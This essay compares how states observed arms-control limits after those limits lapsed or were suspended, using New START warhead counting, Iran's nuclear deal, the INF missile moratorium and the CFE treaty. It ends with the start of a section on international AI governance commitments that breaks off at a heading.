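No real estimate is that reliable, because the bell curve covers only ordinary errors, not an analyst's false assumptions. Russia has about 40 silos built for the SS-18, a Soviet missile that can carry ten warheads and last flew in 2013. Satellite images show that the silos are intact, but not whether they hold working missiles. If an analyst assumed the silos were empty when they were full, the estimate could be 400 warheads too low. The US government was unlikely to make this mistake about 2024, since its inspectors had visited Russian missile bases until March 2020 and it had Russia's base-by-base figures for September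 2022.

The 49 percent figure is not the probability that Russia broke its promise, because the calculation uses only the estimate and its error and leaves out that Russia chooses how many warheads to load. Russia had stayed under the ceiling while inspectors were still coming and could easily go on doing so, which makes an excess less likely. But it had less fear of being caught after 2023, which makes an excess more likely. The published evidence does not show which mattered more.

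Russia could also have gone over the limit without deciding to cheat, because a submarine returned to service. If the submarine carried three warheads on each of its 16 Bulava missiles, the armed forces would first have to remove 47 warheads elsewhere to stay within the limit. A delay would produce the kind of small, brief excess that the State Department thought possible.

### The counting trap

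Independent estimates seem at first to put both countries above the limit. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that Russia had 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026. They estimate that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads of all kinds in February, according to a Russian summary, topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*.

Neither total follows the treaty's counting rules. The researchers count weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed, because crews could load them quickly. New START did not count those weapons and instead counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. The American total also includes about 100 tactical bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover.

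To recount warheads by treaty rules, an assessor counts those on missiles and adds one for each bomber. Russia had about 57 heavy bombers left after a Ukrainian drone attack destroyed roughly ten in June 2025. The United States planned to keep no more than 60 deployed nuclear bombers under the treaty.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on land-based and submarine missiles | 1,596 | 1,370 |
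| Weapons at bomber bases | 200 | 300 |
| Tactical bombs in Europe | none | 100 |
| Researchers' total | 1,796 | 1,770 |
| Bombers, at one warhead each | about 57 | up to 60 |
| Total by treaty rules | about 1,653 | up to 1,430 |

The recount puts the United States at least 120 warheads below the ceiling, with a total close to the 1,419 it declared three years earlier. The apparent excess of 220 warheads came entirely from the counting rules.

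Russia's total remains above 1,550 even after the recount, because its missiles alone account for 1,596 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless write that Russia "appears to remain below the limits", and they attribute the difference between their figures and the treaty's to the rules for counting bombers. Those rules account for about 143 of the 246 warheads by which their total exceeds the ceiling, leaving roughly 100 unexplained.

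The remaining 100 could be real, but they could just as easily come from the assumed number of warheads on each missile. Russia's eight newest submarines carry 128 Bulava missiles. If each missile has one warhead fewer than the researchers assume, the total by treaty rules falls to 1,525. The researchers' estimate therefore cannot show either a breach or compliance. Their statement that Russia appears to be within the limits seems to depend more on Russia's 2022 declaration and stated intentions than on their own count.

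An official American estimate published in March 2026 is of limited help in judging whether Russia kept to the limits, because it includes warheads in storage. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, estimated that Russia had about 2,600 warheads for its long-range missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues note that this was part of the first official American total for the Russian arsenal in more than three decades. Their own strategic total of 2,606 agrees with the estimate, but it also includes stored warheads. Both totals would be the same whether Russia had 1,500 or 1,650 warheads on its missiles.

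### The 97 launchers that Russia still counted

Russia's complaint about converted American launchers was also a dispute over counting. To get down to the limit of 800, the United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia would not accept that these 97 launchers and bombers no longer counted toward the limit.

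If Russia was right about all 97, the American total of launchers and bombers in March 2023 was 897, over the ceiling of 800. The disabled tubes hold no missiles, so they would add nothing to the deployed launchers or warheads. The 41 bombers would add one warhead each, bringing the warhead total to 1,460, still within the limit. If all 41 counted as deployed, the number of deployed missiles and bombers would rise from 662 to 703, over the ceiling of 700.

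Russia's suspicion gained some support after the treaty expired, when American officials were reportedly considering bringing the disabled tubes back into use, so the conversion was evidently reversible. That does not prove Russia's case, because the treaty question was whether a converted tube could still launch a missile, and a tube that first needs repair may not be able to. An outside assessor cannot settle the point, since the United States held the launchers and bombers and Russia's inspectors had stopped coming in 2020. The dispute should still be recorded as unresolved, because Russia never accepted the American count of "800 out of 800".

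### Offers and refusals around the treaty's expiry

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that Putin's September 2025 offer to keep the central limits for another year did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. After the treaty expired, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw ended the ambiguity in a statement that rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

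The administration's stated reasons were mostly about China. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argued that limits agreed in 2010 were no longer relevant now that another nuclear power was expanding its arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes him to defend the refusal and also argues that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty, so keeping the limits would have bound only the United States.

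This argument is right about verification but overstated on the numbers. Accepting Putin's offer would have meant relying on a Russian warhead count that the United States could no longer check. But the State Department had high confidence that Russia was not far above the limits in 2024.

Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed an informal six-month deal in Abu Dhabi in the week the treaty expired. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the idea of an informal extension but confirmed that the two sides had discussed nuclear arms there. He said both sides understood that they should act responsibly and begin talks soon, according to The Independent. Neither government announced a deal on the limits, so the Axios report is evidence only that they discussed one.

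When Lavrov made his conditional promise on 11 February, he added that there was "reason to believe" the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits. He was evidently judging what American forces would do, since Washington had just refused to promise anything.

### Readiness to exceed the limits

The most serious report about American forces came on 10 February, five days after the treaty expired. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) stated in one sentence that the US Navy "has begun" putting more missiles on some submarines. If that was true, the United States had probably already exceeded one of the treaty's limits.

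There are good reasons to doubt it. Semafor named no source for the sentence and called the missiles ICBMs, although ICBMs are land-based. On the same day, TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* (2026) summarized a New York Times report in which reopening the submarine tubes was only a "potential step". In October, Howard wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026) that 20 tubes on each submarine remained operational after the New START conversion. She is a US Navy officer writing about the shortage of tubes, so she would have had strong reason to mention it if the navy were reopening some.

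Reopening a single submarine tube would put the United States over the limit on all launchers and bombers, since it declared exactly 800 in March 2023, unless it has retired something since. Reopening all 56 would bring the total to 856. The other ceilings leave a little more room. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 12 of the 14 submarines are usually operational, with up to 240 missiles and about 1,000 warheads, or a little over four per missile. Filling four more tubes on each of the 12 would add 48 missiles and about 200 warheads, bringing deployed missiles and bombers to around 710 and warheads, counted by treaty rules, to about 1,630.

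The US Air Force has also shown that it could put more warheads on its land-based missiles. On 3 March 2026 it tested a Minuteman III with more than one unarmed reentry vehicle, two of them according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test does not show that any missile in a silo is carrying more than one warhead.

Russia has been preparing too. On 12 May 2026 it announced a successful flight of the Sarmat, the long-delayed successor to the SS-18. This was the missile's first known success since April 2022. New START let both sides modernize their forces, so replacing old missiles is compatible with the limits as long as the totals stay within them.

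The larger question is how fast both countries could load warheads from storage. Kristensen and colleagues, citing a 2023 calculation, estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. By their own 2026 figures, loading all 810 stored strategic warheads would add only about 45 percent to the 1,796 already deployed. They think Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but could need months to fully load its submarines and several years to change every land-based missile. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, expects that the two countries could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

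The estimates of how quickly warheads could be added conflict less than they seem to, because the quickest additions are the weapons at bomber bases. Loading them would put hundreds of warheads on aircraft in days without changing the treaty count, since each bomber would still count as one. A military planner would regard that as a serious build-up, even though a check against the old limits would correctly show no change.

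Russian officials have mostly accused Washington of being ready to build up. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American willingness to use spare nuclear capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). The same month Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the United States had chosen an arms race after refusing to keep the limits voluntarily, as reported in Vedomosti's *Рябков: США выбрали гонку вооружений* (2026). Both charges concern American policy, and neither is a claim that the United States has deployed a particular number of warheads or launchers above a limit, which is what Lavrov's condition requires.

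American officials have been equally unspecific. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told Congress in April that the two countries had entered an environment without formal constraints. That describes their legal position but doesn't show whether either has added warheads.

### From August to December 2026

Half a year after the treaty expired, Kommersant reported that Washington was refusing to discuss the limits in the current circumstances. The Shenzhen summit of 19 November did not change this. Officials had low hopes for a major deal beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), and the joint statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals.

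The summit may have changed China's position in one respect. China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but the Arms Control Association noted that Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition in his published statement. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return for a halt to their own build-up, so China may still have been setting the condition in private.

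In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format. He proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. His proposal would cover both American expansions under discussion, reopening missile tubes and adding warheads.

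In December Lavrov said at a forum in Doha that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful, according to Kommersant. He wanted Russia to reassess the situation first, mentioning French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe and the arsenals of America's allies Britain and France. He was asked about returning to expired agreements and did not withdraw the promise made in February, so his answer is not evidence that the moratorium has ended. It does suggest that Moscow has less interest in using its restraint to bring New START back. Putin had said that Russia would consider in 2027 whether to continue the moratorium.

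### Is either side above the old limits?

By early December 2026 no published evidence had established that either country was above any of the three limits, unless one accepts Russia's objection to the American conversions. The evidence is much stronger for some of the limits than for others:

| Central limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 deployed warheads | Below, at up to about 1,430 | Undetermined; a small excess is possible and a large one unlikely |
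| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Below, with 662 in 2023 and no confirmed increase | Below, at about 575 |
| 800 launchers and bombers in all | At the ceiling in 2023 by its own count, with no confirmed increase | Probably below, with 759 in 2022 |

The figure of 575 for Russia is the sum of about 310 land-based missiles, 208 submarine missiles and 57 bombers, with the SS-18 silos treated as empty. If all 40 silos held missiles, the total would be 615, still well below the limit of 700.

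The Russian warhead count is the weakest entry. The State Department's high confidence applied to 2024, and Russia has since had enough time to load more warheads onto its submarines. Still, American officials spent much of 2026 explaining why they would not keep the limits, and a large Russian excess would have been their best argument. Trump did say that New START was "being grossly violated", The Moscow Times reported, but the violations his State Department had documented concerned access and information. DiNanno talked about China, and Yeaw called the treaty a bad deal. Their failure to cite a large excess is only modest evidence that there was none, since a government may keep such intelligence secret. A small excess would be harder to detect and less useful in an argument, so we can infer very little about it from official silence.

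If inspectors returned and found 1,560 warheads on Russia's deployed missiles, above the New START limit of 1,550, they would also need to know when Russia had loaded them. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States would have considered the excess a violation. Since then, it would break only Lavrov's conditional promise. The United States refused to make such a promise, so it could deploy 1,560 warheads today without breaking a treaty or a promise.

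## How observance without obligation ends

Lavrov's promise to keep the New START limits closely resembles one that Russia made about intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and dropped in 2025. Two other useful comparisons are Iran, which kept to the limits of its nuclear deal for a year after the United States left, and Russia's long absence from the CFE treaty. In each case, an assessor should separately date when the promise ended, when the state first exceeded the limits and when outsiders lost access. These events can be years apart, and the state sometimes exceeds the limits before the other two occur.

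### Iran and the nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restricted Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90. The deal let Iran enrich to at most 3.67 percent and keep up to 300 kg of the product, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That much gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium.

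The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. For another year, IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran had lost much of what it had bargained for, but it hoped the European parties would find ways to keep trading with it. On 8 May 2019, it announced it would stop observing the stockpile limits and gave the other parties 60 days to help before it went further.

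On 1 July the IAEA verified that Iran's stockpile was 205.0 kg, 2.2 kg over the limit. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif said the same day that Iran had passed the limit as planned and would next raise enrichment, according to Iran News Daily. On 7 July Iran told the inspectors that its Natanz plant would enrich to as much as 5 percent. The next day it said the actual level was about 4.5 percent, and the agency used its online monitors to confirm that the level was above 3.67 percent, according to IAEA (2019).

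Metzler (2019) reported in *UN Atomic Watchdog* that the stockpile had reached 241.6 kg by 19 August. Iran was then exceeding two limits, but it still admitted inspectors and kept within a third limit, holding 125.5 of the 130 tons it was allowed of heavy water, which some reactors use. USIP, an American institute that studies conflicts, judged the first breaches reversible and too small to make much difference to how fast Iran could produce material for a bomb.

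Iran declared in January 2020 that it would no longer accept limits on its enrichment work. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. It remained a participant in the deal throughout, and claimed that it was exercising its right under the text to stop performing if sanctions returned. Western governments called these steps violations.

#### Why the date is so exact

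The legal argument did not affect the dating of the excess, because the parties had agreed on a weight limit and how to measure it, and the inspectors had instruments inside the plant. Iran also wanted people to notice the two-kilogram excess, because it was trying to put pressure on Europe.

The stockpile grew by 36.6 kg in the 49 days after 1 July, or about 0.75 kg a day. If Iran was producing at the same rate in late June, it exceeded the limit around 28 June, three days before the agency's measurement. The end of American observance of SALT II, with the 131st bomber, is the only other case so far that anyone can date so closely.

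However, the date depends on the deal's counting rules. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, points out that the stockpile figure leaves out material exempted by the commission that oversaw the deal, and that the exempted quantity is secret. Iran would have exceeded the limit sooner if that material had been counted.

#### From measurement to guesswork

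In February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring it had accepted with the deal. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, as Iran's safeguards agreement under the NPT requires, and the uranium figures stayed reliable for four more years. But inspectors could no longer monitor centrifuge manufacturing.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), the IAEA warned that November that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's declared uranium. This means inspectors can no longer trace the material from one check to the next. Iran had let inspectors into some undamaged sites that autumn, but not the bombed ones.

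A new war began on 28 February 2026. By 13 November inspectors still could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The total is almost 45 times the old limit. These figures describe what Iran had in June 2025, although they are stated as precisely as the 205.0 kg of 2019. Bombs may have buried or destroyed some of the material, and Iran may have moved some. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan one day before the 2025 attacks began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

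Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes the 2015 deal as defunct and reports that the only site inspectors had recently visited was the Bushehr power plant, in September. The dispute now concerns the safeguards agreement, which legally binds Iran. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for not complying. Iran answers that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for air strikes. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that he could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material. His statement reflects missing evidence, as did the State Department's finding on Russian warheads in 2024, and does not mean that he has found a diversion.

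### The moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. Its inspections ended in 2001, so later disputes depended mostly on each side's own intelligence. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing the 9M729, a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia said the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres.

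After the United States left the treaty in August 2019, Putin promised not to deploy formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. Liang (2025) explains in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that Washington and its allies rejected the promise almost immediately because they held that Russia had already deployed one of these missiles, the 9M729.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the United States had told its allies about four 9M729 battalions, a figure based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists has since found signs of a possible fifth. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August and twice in 2022, and a source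 said one had flown 1,200 kilometres.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in the claim being believed, and nobody else has publicly confirmed it. But if the official is right, Russia had the missile in service while the moratorium applied. A flight of 1,200 kilometres would also make Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres hard to believe, although it would not quite prove that the 2019 version could fly that far.

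Russia says the 9M729 was never a banned missile, so the battalions, however many there were, did not count. The best evidence on Russia's side is Putin's offer in October 2020 to let inspectors confirm that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, if Russians could visit American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland to confirm that these could not fire offensive missiles. A government hiding missiles in Kaliningrad would have been unlikely to make this offer. But the visit would have proved nothing about the rest of Russia, and PISM objected that missiles moved behind the Urals could return to Europe in a crisis. In January 2022 Washington said it was willing to discuss restrictions on such missiles, but it broke off the wider talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

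#### How the condition changed

The Russian Foreign Ministry ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025, declaring that the conditions for it had vanished, TASS reported. The ministry was partly right about the facts. The US Army had taken Typhon, a launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines in April 2024 and to exercises in Australia in July 2025. A ground-launched Tomahawk would have violated the INF Treaty.

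The ministry had a weaker case in Europe. Putin's promise applied region by region, so Typhon's presence in the Philippines arguably released Russia from it in Asia but not in Europe. The US Navy had brought a container launcher to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in 2023, but it had not yet test-fired a Tomahawk from that type of launcher. The American missiles planned for Germany had not arrived. The original condition had been deployment, but the ministry now treated the prospect of deployment as enough, saying that "the situation is developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in both regions (Kyiv Post's translation).

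Russia also had a new missile that it wanted to use, the Oreshnik. It had fired one at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024, and on 1 August 2025, three days before the ministry's statement, Putin said that serial production had begun. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, gives the missile's probable range with several warheads as about 3,500 kilometres. From satellite images, he and his colleagues concluded that Russia was preparing to station it at a former airfield in Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border. On 30 December Russia's defence ministry released a video of Oreshnik launchers in Belarusian forests, according to the Atlantic Council's *Belarus hosts nuclear-capable Russian missiles despite talk of US thaw*.

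The Atlantic Council says the move was meant to help Russia strike targets throughout Europe. That is doubtful if Lewis has the right site, because five kilometres add almost nothing to such a missile's reach. The deployment looks more like a political signal to NATO and a favour to Belarus. It removed any remaining doubt about whether Russia was still observing the INF Treaty's limits, since nobody disputes that the Oreshnik has a range the treaty banned.

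### Conventional forces in Europe

Putin signed the decree suspending the CFE treaty in July 2007, and it took effect 150 days later, on 12 December. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) said Russia would stop providing information and accepting inspections, and would not be bound by any numerical limits. It added that Russia had "no plans" for a massive build-up "in the present circumstances", and that later numbers would depend partly on whether its partners showed restraint. The statement about a build-up was a forecast, and it committed Russia to even less than Lavrov's promise does.

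#### What Russia held

The treaty allowed Russia 6,400 tanks, 11,480 armoured combat vehicles, 6,415 artillery pieces, 3,450 combat aircraft and 890 attack helicopters west of the Urals. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* gives these ceilings and says they were higher than Russia needed or could reach. Russia never again issued a count under the treaty's rules, so nobody can compare the ceilings with its actual holdings. It probably stayed below the overall ceilings in the first years, mainly because it lacked the equipment to reach them.

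The limits Russia did find restrictive were those on its "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, which include the Caucasus. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) reports that in 2007, before the suspension, when Russia was still a full party, it was above most of the flank limits in force but within the looser ones of the adapted treaty of 1999, which never entered into force. The department observed that Russia seemed to be acting as if the adapted treaty already applied.

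These comparisons left out more than 225 tanks, almost 600 armoured vehicles and close to 250 artillery pieces that Russia had reported as temporarily deployed in Armenia, Ukraine and its own flank zone.

#### What other exchanges showed

Russia continued to give some information to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members exchange military data under separate political agreements. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*, Russia's report to OSCE members at the end of 2007 was less precise about weapons and their locations than the data exchanged under the CFE Treaty.

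Russian data for January 2010 were still useful. They placed a considerable amount of heavy equipment in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia had occupied since the war of August 2008. The State Department thought the equipment almost certainly came from two units normally based in the Russian flank zone, and concluded that Russia was therefore likely to be below the adapted flank limits at home. An assessor who looked only at the totals would have recorded an improvement, but the same evidence showed that Russia was breaking the treaty's rule against stationing forces in a country without its consent.

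Eurasia Daily Monitor suggests that CFE inspections could have warned of the attack on Georgia, and that Russia may have suspended the treaty mainly to escape them. In November 2007, Russia's chief of the general staff had complained that the treaty let the Americans constantly monitor his troops' readiness. His complaint fits the theory but doesn't prove that he was planning a war. Inspectors might have noticed units preparing to move, but they would have learned little from the numbers alone, since the State Department found that the war raised Russia's excess on the flanks only slightly and temporarily.

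Azerbaijan did the reverse. It remained a party, supported the treaty in public and admitted some inspectors, but its own data for January 2010 showed that it had over 300 more tanks and artillery pieces than its limits allowed.

#### How the other parties responded

NATO's members kept supplying data and asking for inspections rather than responding in kind, and by the end of November 2010 Russia had refused 90 of their requests. At their Lisbon summit that month, they warned that this situation could not continue indefinitely. A year later the United States stopped sharing treaty data with Russia and accepting Russian inspections, but it continued to carry out the treaty with all the other parties. Its allies did much the same.

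Russia attended the CFE Treaty's consultative group until March 2015. In early 2023 it also withheld its annual OSCE data, blaming the Czech Republic and Ukraine for withholding theirs, according to the Arms Control Association's magazine, Arms Control Today. Its withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 7 November 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2023). The United States then suspended its treaty obligations to every other party from 7 December, citing a "fundamental change of circumstances", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA suspends fulfillment of obligations under CFE Treaty from Dec 7*. Russia had cited the same ground when it suspended New START nine months earlier, and Washington had rejected it.

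A State Department official said that Russia's withdrawal would "change nothing on the ground", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. That was fair, because Russia's participation had ended in practice almost sixteen years before it ended legally.

### Warning, visibility and the way back

| | Iran | Intermediate-range missiles | CFE treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
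| End of the promise | May 2019, in part | August 2025 | December 2007 |
| First excess | About 28 June 2019 | Before August 2019, by NATO's account; by December 2025 on any account | Flank limits before the suspension; no proof for the overall ceilings |
| Loss of outside access | Partial in 2021, nearly complete from June 2025 | Inspections ended in 2001 | Inspections in 2007, OSCE data in 2023 |
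| Public warning | Seven weeks before the excess | Sixteen months before the announcement | Seven and a half months before the suspension |
| Return to the limits | Simple in 2019, very hard now | Quick for launchers, slow for factories | Simple on paper; never happened |

Iran gave the least notice before exceeding the limits, but the excess did the least harm at first because everyone could see how small it was. Russia gave more notice, but of a change in policy. If NATO is right about the 9M729, Russia had already changed its forces years earlier without warning.

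In August 2019, Iran could have returned to its stockpile limit by diluting or exporting 39 kg of low-enriched uranium. It would now have to start by accounting for nine tons, and its engineers would still know how to enrich to 60 percent. A limit on where mobile missiles are deployed is easier to restore, because a brigade can leave as quickly as it arrived. But restoring that limit is also worth less, because the brigade can return just as easily, which was PISM's objection to the 2020 offer.

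The CFE suspension was legally the simplest to undo. Russia's Foreign Ministry said in 2007 that the president could restore the treaty's operation fairly quickly by his own decision. No president did so, because Russia's conditions included changes to the treaty that NATO would not make. An assessor should therefore ask what the state wants in return before calling a step reversible.

### Signs beforehand, and false alarms

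The wording changed before all three endings, but the new wording was a poor guide to timing unless it included a date. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned in April 2024 that American deployments would end the missile moratorium. Lavrov signalled that December that Moscow would have to respond, and in June 2025 Ryabkov said the moratorium was "coming to its logical end", according to The Moscow Times (2025). Each statement indicated the right direction, but Russia did not act until sixteen months after the first warning.

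The CFE case contains a clearer false alarm. Putin announced a freeze on compliance in April 2007. RFE/RL's *Russia Will Not Notify West Of Troop Movements* (2007) reports that Sergei Ivanov, a deputy prime minister, said on 4 May that Russia would no longer tell the West about troop movements. But Russia supplied its flank data for July and kept sending treaty notifications until 12 December. Russia's formal 150-day notice was accurate to the day. So was Iran's 60-day deadline, which expired on 7 July 2019, the day Iran told inspectors about the higher enrichment.

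An end to inspections or data exchange is a more alarming sign, but it has a mixed record as a warning. Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 20 to 60 percent within two months of cutting back monitoring in 2021. Nobody has shown that a large numerical build-up followed when Russia stopped inspections under the CFE treaty in 2007 and later under New START.

New units are strong evidence that a state has stopped observing a limit, but they appear late, because a battalion that analysts can count has already been through production, training and delivery. In September 2026, a year after the moratorium ended, Ukraine's intelligence chief reported that parts of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). Data on units can also mislead. Russia's OSCE figures for January 2009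 suggested that it had more naval combat aircraft in Ukraine than a bilateral agreement allowed, but the apparent excess had gone a year later.

Test flights give earlier warning but more false alarms. Years before the Oreshnik, Russia flew the RS-26 missile more than 2,000 kilometres with a full payload, and no deployment followed. The US government says that Russia developed the Oreshnik from that missile. The Oreshnik launch at Dnipro in November 2024 was a better sign of deployment, because official threats accompanied it and production soon followed. The American and Russian missile tests of 2026 are so far more like the RS-26 test, because no confirmed increase above the New START limits has followed either.

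Budgets helped least in these cases. Iran exceeded its first limit with centrifuges it already had, and Russia publishes little about what it spends on missiles. American plans are easier to follow. In June 2025 an army office advertised for four prototypes of another mobile Tomahawk launcher, in a public notice that Russia could read. But a contract for prototypes shows what a government may want in several years, and it would not have helped anyone predict the month in which Russia gave up its moratorium.

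The ministry's statement of August 2025 turned a condition about American deployments into one about American preparations. A similar change may be the most useful sign for judging Lavrov's promise. Russian officials already complain that Washington is ready to build up. If they start to claim that this readiness breaks Lavrov's condition, Russia may be preparing to drop the promise while American forces are still within every ceiling.

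## AI commitments so far: what was promised and what was done

None of the main international commitments sets a numerical limit on AI development, such as a ceiling on training compute, chips or data centres, so AI has no equivalent of the 1,550-warhead limit. Governments and companies have mostly promised to follow procedures: to assess risks, test models, publish policies and, in one case, stop if a risk becomes too great. An assessor can still compare these promises with conduct, but first has to decide what would count as keeping them.

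### Who has promised what

| Commitment | Who has joined | Legal force | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed, only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not yet in force | Notice at any time, effective after three to four months |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Voluntary | No exit clause; companies may change their approach if they explain why |
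| EU AI Act (2024) | Covers companies that offer AI in the EU | Binding law, with fines | A company can stop offering its models there |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that choose to sign | Voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act | Leaving the code does not end duties under the Act |
| US–China AI dialogue (2026) | Two governments | Political | Either can stop taking part |
| White House accord (2026) | Donald Trump and six companies | Voluntary | No legal barrier to leaving |

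#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, drew up the only treaty on the list. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). China and Russia have not signed. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) showed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May.

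The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Even if four more signatories had ratified it at the end of October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

Once in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would do little to restrain the training of new models. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security.

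Each party can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures". A party may amend its declaration at any time, so it could ask less of its companies without leaving the convention, provided it still addressed the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A party can also leave without giving a reason, whereas New START required a withdrawing state to cite extraordinary events.

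#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When the UK government announced the commitments, it stressed that the companies included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, comes closer to a limit than anything else on the list. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

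The companies also said that their approaches might evolve and that they would publish their reasons if this happened. This provision covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one that contains the promise not to develop. A company that dropped that promise and explained why could therefore argue that it was still keeping the commitments. Critics could answer that only the approach may change, and that the company must still manage severe risks effectively. The text supports both readings and names nobody to decide between them.

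#### The EU AI Act and its code

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP described in the opening section would trigger these duties, but its developer could lawfully continue to 10²⁶ FLOP or beyond. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but that power depends on the model's risks and the company's compliance, not on a compute ceiling.

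The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine their developers from August 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties.

EU governments have been slow to do their own part. The Armenian news site mitk.am (2026) reported in November 2026 that 16 of the 27 member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing a national enforcement body. Six had not chosen one, and ten had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against them. These states are legally bound and have not complied, but the delay matters less for the most powerful models because the Commission itself enforces the rules on those. EU lawmakers have also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to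 December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment in force since July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

#### The US–China dialogue

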